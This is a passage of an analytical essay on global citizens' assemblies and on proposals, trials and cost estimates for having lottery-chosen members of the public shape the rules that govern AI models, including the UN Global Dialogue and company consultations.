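The political scientist Farsan Ghassim rejects such adjustments. At an event reported by Democracy Without Borders, he warned that "any deviation from randomness chips away at legitimacy". He is right if legitimacy means that everyone has an equal chance of selection. But if the assembly is used as evidence of world opinion, organisers can correct for the deviation by weighting votes, as pollsters routinely do. They could give the people who would lose their homes 18 seats, so that others hear from them, and then count their votes as 1% of the total. This would improve the discussion without distorting the estimate, although 18 people is still a small sample of that group.

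*How to constitute global citizens' forums* likewise recommends combining selection methods, using a proposed assembly on genome editing as its example. It judges each method partly by the assembly's purpose, such as recommending policies or informing governments about public opinion. This is more useful than asking which method is most legitimate in general. For an assembly meant to find out what losing an island would mean, for example, including islanders matters more than having a perfect sample.

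### A comparison with existing representation

No existing institution represents humanity well either. In his foreword to the evaluation by Curato and colleagues, Dryzek argues that critics should compare the Global Assembly with the available alternatives as well as with an ideal. He calls the UN's consultations on its 2015 development goals "haphazard and largely inconsequential". He thinks international NGOs do valuable work, but that their members are unrepresentative and organisations from rich countries dominate. The table extends his comparison to all three claims and adds government delegations.

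| | Evidence of informed opinion | Fair chance to take part | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government delegations | Little, since diplomats follow instructions | None, since governments appoint them | Can commit their states, whether or not anyone elected the government |
| International NGOs | Mainly of what staff and supporters think | Best for people with time, money and contacts | Only over their own organisations |
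| Open UN consultations | Little, since participants select themselves | Open to those who hear of them and can respond | None |
| Global Assembly | Some, from a small but broad group | Nearly equal between places, unequal around each point | None |

The comparison favours the assembly on evidence and fairness, but it leaves out two advantages of NGOs. People who support Oxfam know what it stands for, so they have reason to expect it to say what they would say, and their trust isn't blind in Lafont's sense. An NGO can also follow a negotiation for years, whereas an assembly disbands. The two therefore work best together, with the assembly showing what a cross-section of people concluded and NGOs pressing governments to respond.

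Of the three claims, the 2021 design came closest to supporting the one about fairness. If every host had recruited at random, it would have given most people a roughly equal chance of being chosen and the practical help they needed to take part. The Declaration shows that people from very different countries could accept the same broad principles after studying the subject together. It is much weaker evidence of what most of humanity would give up for those principles. The design gave members no authority over anyone else. The organisers could have stated all this in one sentence below the Declaration's title: 98 people from nearly 50 countries, selected by lottery from candidates whom local organisations had recruited, studied the climate crisis for ten weeks, and a majority approved each statement.

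## Worldwide deliberation about AI: proposals, trials and the step into model behaviour

The Global Assembly wrote for governments that had not asked for its advice. A worldwide assembly on AI could also address the companies that train AI models, which can act faster than governments because retraining a model changes its answers to everyone who uses it. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) argued early on, in an article for *Fortune*, for giving people chosen by lottery a part in such decisions. Two of them have since made more detailed proposals, as has a campaign that involves several organisers of the 2021 assembly.

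### An assembly as a witness between rivals

The newest proposal concerns the pace of AI development rather than the values of any one model. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower improvement of AI models. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours, and both promised independent evaluators employee-level access to their systems. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) argue that such promises do not end the race, because each company still fears its competitors and the US and Chinese governments fear each other.

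Landemore and Tang, who was Taiwan's first digital minister, compare the situation to a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any hunter can leave and catch a hare alone. Everyone prefers a share of the stag, so a hunter leaves only if he fears that somebody else will. The overgrazed pasture that Vlerick used to explain climate negotiations is a harder problem, because each shepherd gains by adding a sheep whatever the others do.

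Trust matters a great deal in a stag hunt. Suppose that keeping a safe, shared pace is worth 4 to each lab if they all do it and nothing to a lab if any other races, while racing is worth 3 whatever the others do. A lab should then keep the pace only if it thinks there is a more than 75% chance that all the others will too. With five labs, each of the other four has to be about 93% reliable, since 0.93⁴ is roughly 0.75.

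To create that much confidence, Landemore and Tang want verification and a witness all sides believe. Evaluators whom the labs bring in to judge them against the labs' own risk thresholds cannot reassure a rival lab, let alone a rival government. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of labs and national governments.

Members chosen by lottery could not inspect a training run themselves, but they could choose the inspectors, question them in public and decide whether their answers were good enough. They would have no shares in a lab and no career in a ministry, which is an advantage over most people who understand the subject. But suspicious governments would look closely at how members were selected. In 2021 local hosts decided who entered the selection pool, and nobody could calculate a person's chance of being recruited.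 An American official would also wonder whether members living in China could safely contradict their government. An assembly that acts as a witness needs a lottery that a hostile observer can check, and the 2021 method would not meet that requirement.

The stag hunt may also be the wrong model for some of the players. A government that expects a lead in AI to be both decisive and safe would rather race than slow down with the others. A trusted witness could expose that government sooner, but could not change its mind by reassuring it about the others.

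### A consultation in three stages

A month earlier, Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, had proposed asking the whole world what AI is for. She would prefer meetings in person in as many countries as possible, but doubts that there is time. Her plan therefore starts with the fastest method and adds slower ones:

1. Within months, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask people what they want from AI, what it should never do and who should govern it. Models would combine the answers into a short interim text that also showed where regions disagreed.
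2. People would then discuss the text with each other online, with AI facilitators, and correct both the recommendations and the reasons for them.
3. Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would send their results to a global citizens' assembly. It could ratify the text, amend it or replace it.

No court could enforce the resulting "global constitution". Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments violate but also cite against each other.

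She raises several objections to her own first stage, including that chatbot users are not a fair sample of humanity and that the models summarising their answers are not neutral. She cites an investigation by *The Economist*, which compared 25 models with a survey of values in 88 countries and found some models more secular or more individualist than any society surveyed. She replies that many early democratic constitutions excluded women, and that later generations corrected this without discarding them.

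The comparison is weaker than it looks because those corrections often took a century or more, and Landemore is in a hurry because she fears the world may not have even a few years. First drafts also tend to last. In 2021, Global Assembly members approved every statement the editors put to the first vote. If chatbots wrote the first version of a global constitution, later participants would probably spend most of their time editing its wording.

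The first stage would also leave out everyone without internet access. That is still 2.2 billion people, more than a quarter of humanity, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), in which five coalitions of campaign groups assess the UN's work on AI. The Global Assembly's community hosts were there largely to include such people. Landemore would bring them in at the third stage, to comment on a text that people with internet access had already agreed.

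In August she wanted AI companies to host a consultation, but in September she and Tang wanted an assembly free of them. The two proposals are compatible if the companies only deliver the questions and pass on the answers. A company that also wrote the questions and summarised the replies would control much of the agenda.

### The Citizens' Track at the UN

The Citizens' Track on AI starts from institutions instead. Rich Wilson, an organiser of both the 2021 and 2026 assemblies, co-wrote its 2026 white paper with three others. The paper proposes that local groups hold community assemblies on AI, that a transnational assembly deliberate on the same issues, and that international bodies create "docking points" where officials have to consider the results. Both docking and community assemblies come from the climate work.

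Their main target is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments, companies and civil society that the General Assembly established in August 2025. For the first meeting, Davies (2026), in the campaign's *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, asked the UN to show delegates the results of existing public dialogues, name questions that needed wider deliberation, and invite assemblies around the world to answer them before the 2027 meeting. He also suggested live video links so that ordinary people could question the experts in Geneva. For later years, he wanted places on the agenda for a transnational assembly and a record of how public input had changed the discussions.

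The Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, reported in *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* that delegations from 163 countries attended, with more than 3,000 participants in all. The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* announced the white paper's launch as an official side event. The next day, participants in a meeting for civil society and companies at the UN's Geneva headquarters "co-designed a Citizens' Track", according to the Global Network Initiative's *Report Launch*.

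Governments promised little in return. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs saw agreement emerging: AI's promise and risks, the gap between countries that can develop AI and those that can't, human rights and the protection of children, and international cooperation. None of them mentions citizens' assemblies. International cooperation includes "multistakeholder engagement", but a government can satisfy that by meeting companies and NGOs. The five coalitions found that even organised groups had few chances to engage directly with governments.

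The campaign got rooms, an audience and some useful contacts, roughly what the Global Assembly had got in Glasgow. It is better placed in one respect, because the next meeting, the second Dialogue, is already set for 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), the Dialogue's co-chairs are expected to work towards common understandings on priority areas. Campaigners therefore have several months to find out what those areas will be and to hold assemblies about them.

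At the end of July the campaign's next steps had no dedicated budget, according to *Tim weeknotes* (2026), a diary by Davies of Connected by Data, the campaign's interim secretariat. He still aimed for hundreds of community assemblies in time for the next Dialogue, and the campaign held workshops in September to design a toolkit for them. Three hundred meetings of 25 people would involve 7,500 participants, nearly six times as many as took part in the community assemblies of 2021.

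Davies's best evidence that the approach can work comes from England, where the Department for Education commissioned materials in 2025 to help teachers hold classroom discussions about generative AI. More than 1,000 students took part within six weeks. They stressed how important their relationships with teachers were, and Davies reports that the government changed its standards for AI in schools as a result. The department had asked for the discussions and had a document to revise. The UN Dialogue has not yet produced a binding document, so a similar exercise there would have nothing comparable to change.

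### What companies and governments have tried

AI companies have run larger consultations than campaigners could afford. Landemore gives most of the figures for them in the table below.

| Exercise | Who took part | What they did | What the sponsor did with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Assembly, 2021 | About 100 people from 49 countries, by lottery, including people without internet access | Deliberated for 68 hours and wrote a text | There was no institutional sponsor |
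| Meta and Stanford forum, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | Discussed harassment in virtual reality in small online groups | Meta received the results as advice |
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot | Anthropic trained an experimental model on the rules |
| Anthropic's interviews, 2025 | Nearly 81,000 users of its model Claude, in 159 countries and 70 languages | Answered an AI interviewer's questions | Anthropic learned about users' habits and hopes |
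| OpenAI's collective alignment survey, 2025 | About 1,000 people in several countries | Ranked alternative answers to difficult requests | OpenAI changed parts of its guidelines |
| Snohomish County, Washington | 40 residents, by lottery | Deliberated over three weekends | The county received 35 recommendations |

Meta's forums come closest to the 2021 assembly, because people from many countries talked to each other. Fishkin's laboratory at Stanford helped run the first forum, using methods from his Deliberative Polls. Meta held two more in 2023 and 2024 on generative AI, each with more than 1,000 participants. In the 2023 forum, most participants accepted chatbots that behave like humans, as long as users know they are talking to a machine. Meta chose the subjects, and participants needed an internet connection good enough for an online discussion.

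Anthropic used its own product, Claude, to interview 81,000 people in one week, 800 times as many as the Global Assembly. On a yes-or-no question, a random sample of that size would have a sampling error of about a third of a percentage point, compared with ten points for a sample of 100. But the interviews covered only Claude users who chose to answer, so interviewing more of them would not reveal what a farmer without a phone thinks. No participant heard another disagree, either.

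OpenAI's survey had the most direct link to model behaviour. OpenAI compared people's rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should act. The two mostly agreed, and where they didn't, the company revised some passages and decided which revisions to accept. An earlier OpenAI programme, Democratic Inputs to AI, had paid ten of nearly 1,000 applicant teams to try out ways of consulting the public. Landemore, who advised the programme, thinks what followed fell far short of what OpenAI's reach would have allowed.

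Outside the labs, the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project regularly runs online Global Dialogues with about 1,000 people at a time, which makes it possible to follow changes in opinion. A coalition that includes UN agencies plans Deliberative Polls on AI in more than 100 countries, according to Davies.

The assembly in Snohomish County was far smaller and considered how the county government should use AI. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that members each worked at least 25 hours, over 1,000 hours in total, and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations.

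### From a judgement to a model's behaviour

A government can adopt a recommendation by passing a law, but an AI developer has to turn it into something that affects a model's training, and several people make choices in the process. Collective Constitutional AI is the clearest example, although it took place in 2023 and involved only Americans.

Anthropic already trained its models with a "constitution", a written list of principles. A model criticises its draft answers using a principle and rewrites them. It also compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better. Further training then rewards the model for producing answers like the ones it picked.

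For the experiment, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked the public for principles. Participants used Polis, a website where people submit short statements and vote on each other's. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, kept statements with broad support, merged similar ones and reworded them as instructions for choosing between two answers. About half of the ideas in the resulting public constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. Landemore reports that the model trained on the public constitution was less biased in some areas than the standard model.

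This showed that public input can get into a model without ruining it. However, the participants voted on sentences, and a model trained on an agreed sentence can give answers that nobody expected. The participants might have noticed such answers, but their involvement ended before the training started. The exercise also had little effect on Anthropic's policy. In January 2026 the company published a new constitution for Claude. According to Landemore, a small internal team wrote it with comments from outside experts and from the model itself.

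A worldwide assembly could follow a longer route:

1. Members discuss concrete cases, such as a request that a model could answer in three different ways, and vote on the best answer.
2. They write a rule that explains their votes and states which consideration wins when two conflict.
3. Engineers add the rule to the model's specification and produce training examples from it.
4. Independent testers give the trained model cases on which members have voted but which the engineers have never seen.
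5. Members compare the new model's answers with the old one's, without knowing which is which, and say whether the rule does what they meant.

The fourth step needs only a moderate number of cases. If members judge 200 cases and the organisers withhold 50, a model that matches the majority in 45 of the 50 scores 90%, with a margin of error from about 79% to 96%. Testers could easily tell this model from one that did not follow the rule, but not from one whose true score was 93%. They should leave out cases on which members split almost evenly, since no answer to those could be clearly wrong.

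The fifth step would have been useful for the climate declaration too. Members who approved a demand on ecocide never saw a court apply it to a case. An AI assembly can see its rules applied within weeks, because a model can answer as many test cases as members want to read.

Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* describes a council of 100 Americans, representative of the country, who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. They would select three constitutions from a pool submitted by AI labs and others, without drafting any themselves. Choosing between finished texts avoids the vague compromises that drafting in a large group tends to produce, and engineers could use the winning texts as they are. But the council could not choose an option nobody had submitted. It is also hard to predict from a long document how a model will behave, so members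 would still need to see test cases.

### One principle rewritten as a rule

The 2021 Declaration ends with a call for an energy transition that is fair to those with less. An AI assembly could easily adopt a counterpart, such as "AI systems should be fair to those with less", because few people would vote against it.

A company that sells farm chemicals might offer free advice by phone through an AI model and instruct the model to recommend only the company's products. A farmer describes a pest and asks for the cheapest treatment. The company's spray costs $12, and the model has information about a $5 generic with the same active ingredient.

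| Possible rule | What the farmer hears | Why it might be fair |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the company's instruction | Buy the $12 spray | Sales pay for free advice that she would not otherwise get |
| Follow it, but disclose it | Buy the $12 spray, though this service covers only one company's products | She knows that she should compare prices |
| Put the user's interest first | Buy the $5 generic | She saves more than half the price |

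Members could approve the principle unanimously and still split three ways over the farmer's case. If they chose the second option, the rule might read: "When a company limits which products a model may recommend, the model follows the limit but tells the user about it before recommending anything."

This rule settles the original request but leaves other questions open. The farmer may ask directly whether something cheaper exists, and the model must then either name the generic or decline to answer. The company's spray may be dangerous without gloves, and she may not own any. If so, most members would probably want safety to override the company's limit, but the rule doesn't mention safety. The company might also close the service if the warning reduced sales too much, and some members might then prefer a weaker warning to no advice.

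The rule no longer includes the words "those with less", and restoring them would be difficult because a model rarely knows how rich its users are. To treat poor farmers differently, it would have to ask about their income or guess it from their language and location, which many people would find insulting. The simplest way to protect poor users may be to give everyone the same protection.

A climate treaty can leave each country to decide what fairness requires, but a model has to respond whenever a farmer asks it a question. If the assembly members' rule doesn't cover that question, the developer's engineers in effect decide the answer, perhaps without noticing. Members don't have to foresee every case, but they should know which ones they are leaving to the company. They could also let some answers vary between countries, for example where local law already restricts advertising to farmers.

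### Cost and speed

The Global Assembly raised just under $10,000 for each member. With 98 members able to attend for 68 hours each, the total comes to about $146 per hour of a member's time, not counting the volunteers' time.

An AI assembly on the same scale would cost somewhat more, around $1.3 million in total. Professional interpreters would add roughly $218,000 at $50 an hour, and an extra eight hours for members to examine the trained model would add about $114,000. The total still leaves out volunteers, the engineers' work and the cost of training. A large AI company could easily afford this, but a campaign such as the Citizens' Track would need outside funders for most of it.

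Speed is a greater difficulty. The 2026 climate assembly took about six months, from the location lottery in September 2025 until members finished in mid-March, not counting the time needed to design the process. Large AI companies release new models several times a year, so an assembly that judged a particular model would often report after a newer one was in use.

The assembly should therefore judge conflicts that recur, such as the one between the farmer and the chemical company. Testers could then run the withheld cases on each new model as soon as it came out, without bringing the members back. A standing assembly could deal with new kinds of conflict. If the same 100 members met for three hours a month, it would cost about $44,000 a month at the 2021 rate, and the organisers would already have recruited and trained everyone.

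Emergencies leave no time for an assembly to deliberate. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* (2026) proposes that an assembly set limits in advance within which officials can act quickly, and that it may review afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. This is a sensible division of work for decisions such as suspending a dangerous model, though officials would still have to interpret the limits in situations no member had imagined.

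Faster methods can also help. Anthropic completed its 81,000 interviews in only a week. Organisers could use them to identify the problems people meet most often and turn those problems into cases for an assembly. Members would then have a better agenda than one based on experts' guesses, and the interviews would not have to replace deliberation.

### Testing whether answers repeat

Developers who change a model worldwide on the advice of one assembly should know whether another would have given the same advice. Nobody could check this in 2021, because there was only one Core Assembly, but checking would be fairly easy with AI cases.

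Five assemblies could judge the same 20 cases without contacting one another. If each chose between two answers by tossing a coin, all five would agree on about one case in 16, or one or two of the 20. If they agreed on 15, something other than chance would clearly be involved.

Organisers could run five separate assemblies without recruiting five times as many people. The assembly in Snohomish County worked with 40 members, and five groups of that size would cost about $2 million at the 2021 rate. A single assembly of 200 would in theory have the same margin of error, about seven points, but a persuasive speaker or a bad summary could influence all its members without anyone being able to tell. With five separate groups, such effects would show up as differences between their results.

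The five groups might still agree only because they all watched the same talks and repeated the speaker. To check this, two teams of experts with different views could each prepare a set of materials, with some groups using one set and some the other. Answers that stayed the same with both sets would deserve more weight than answers that changed with the materials, which the experts would have decided. Groups that used the same translation system could also be misled by the same mistakes, so organisers should vary the system too.

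*Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* also argues for lottery-chosen groups that work in parallel, but with a different topic for each. That would cover more topics for the same money. A good compromise would be to give each group its own topic plus a few cases that all of them judge.

Some answers will differ from one assembly to the next. In those cases, a developer could let users choose, allow regional differences, or keep its existing rule and publish the disagreement. Any of these would be more honest than reporting the answer of whichever assembly happened to meet.

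### Who controls the process

The most serious objection to these proposals and trials is that AI companies could capture them. A company that pays for an assembly may choose a harmless question, supply the software and the experts, and then adopt only the advice it likes. Meta asked thousands of people about harassment in virtual reality, a real problem, but did not ask them whether to build the platform.

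*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) separates how far an organisation uses a democratic process to make its decisions from how good that process is. A forum can have excellent discussions but no power, while a poorly run one can decide the outcome. The second case is more dangerous, because a company could claim public authority for a rule that a badly recruited group approved in an afternoon.

Landemore wants the UN to convene the final assembly and companies to be kept from owning the process. That would help with appearances, but after the July Dialogue it is hard to be confident that governments want the job. More modest safeguards would not depend on governments. A company could pay into a fund that other people manage. Before the first meeting, it could promise to publish, by a fixed date, which rules it had adopted, changed or rejected, and why. It could also let outside testers run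 the withheld cases. If a company refused all three, members would have reason to doubt its commitment before they agreed to take part.

Campaigners, like companies, could capture a citizens' assembly. The members of the Global Assembly ended up asking for more citizens' assemblies, which was the organisers' own goal. Many groups that support the Citizens' Track want stronger regulation of AI. In his submission to the UN, Davies cites surveys that suggest most people agree with them, including one across 42 countries in which 70% of people thought regulation was necessary. These results are a reason to ask the public, but a fair assembly must also be able to conclude that a proposed rule would do more harm than good.

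### What members need to know

Members of an AI assembly would depend on experts even more than members of the 2021 climate assembly did. The climate assembly could draw on the IPCC's reports, which most climate scientists accept. Researchers disagree more about how dangerous AI is, and many of those who best understand the most capable models work for the companies that make them. In the proposal for an American council, members would spend three months learning about AI from materials compiled by government and industry experts, who have an interest in how the members vote.

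The UN now has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which published a report shortly before the July Dialogue. In Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), the panel's co-chair, Maria Ressa, describes its work as independent science "drawn from every region". The panel's reports would be a better starting point for an assembly than a lab's own briefing. Assembly members also need to hear experts contradict each other and to question them in person, which members in 2021 could rarely do.

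In 2023, the People's Panel on AI brought together a group of people in Britain with no particular experience of AI governance. They spent four days following that year's AI Safety Summit, watching its webcasts and questioning experts who had attended. Davies reports that they produced nuanced recommendations. He works for the organisation behind the panel, so his praise needs some caution, but his account suggests that newcomers can quickly learn enough to ask good questions.

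Some people doubt that members who have never used AI could judge it. The trials in Britain and Washington State do little to resolve this doubt, because most people there have smartphones and have heard of chatbots. About a third of the Global Assembly's members could not read fully, and a similar group would include people who had never used a chatbot. These members would need to try a model in their own language, with someone to help them, before they discussed rules for it.

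People without an internet connection may still have more experience of AI than they realise. The five civil society coalitions note that AI is changing welfare, farming and health care across the Global South faster than institutions can monitor it. A clinic or welfare office may use a model to make decisions about people who are offline, and those people can describe what happened to them.

Concrete cases also require less technical knowledge than general principles about "alignment" or "autonomy". A farmer who has never used a chatbot can say whether an adviser ought to mention the cheaper spray, because she has dealt with salesmen who didn't. Testers can measure how often a model gets the dose wrong, which she can't judge herself, and tell her before she votes.
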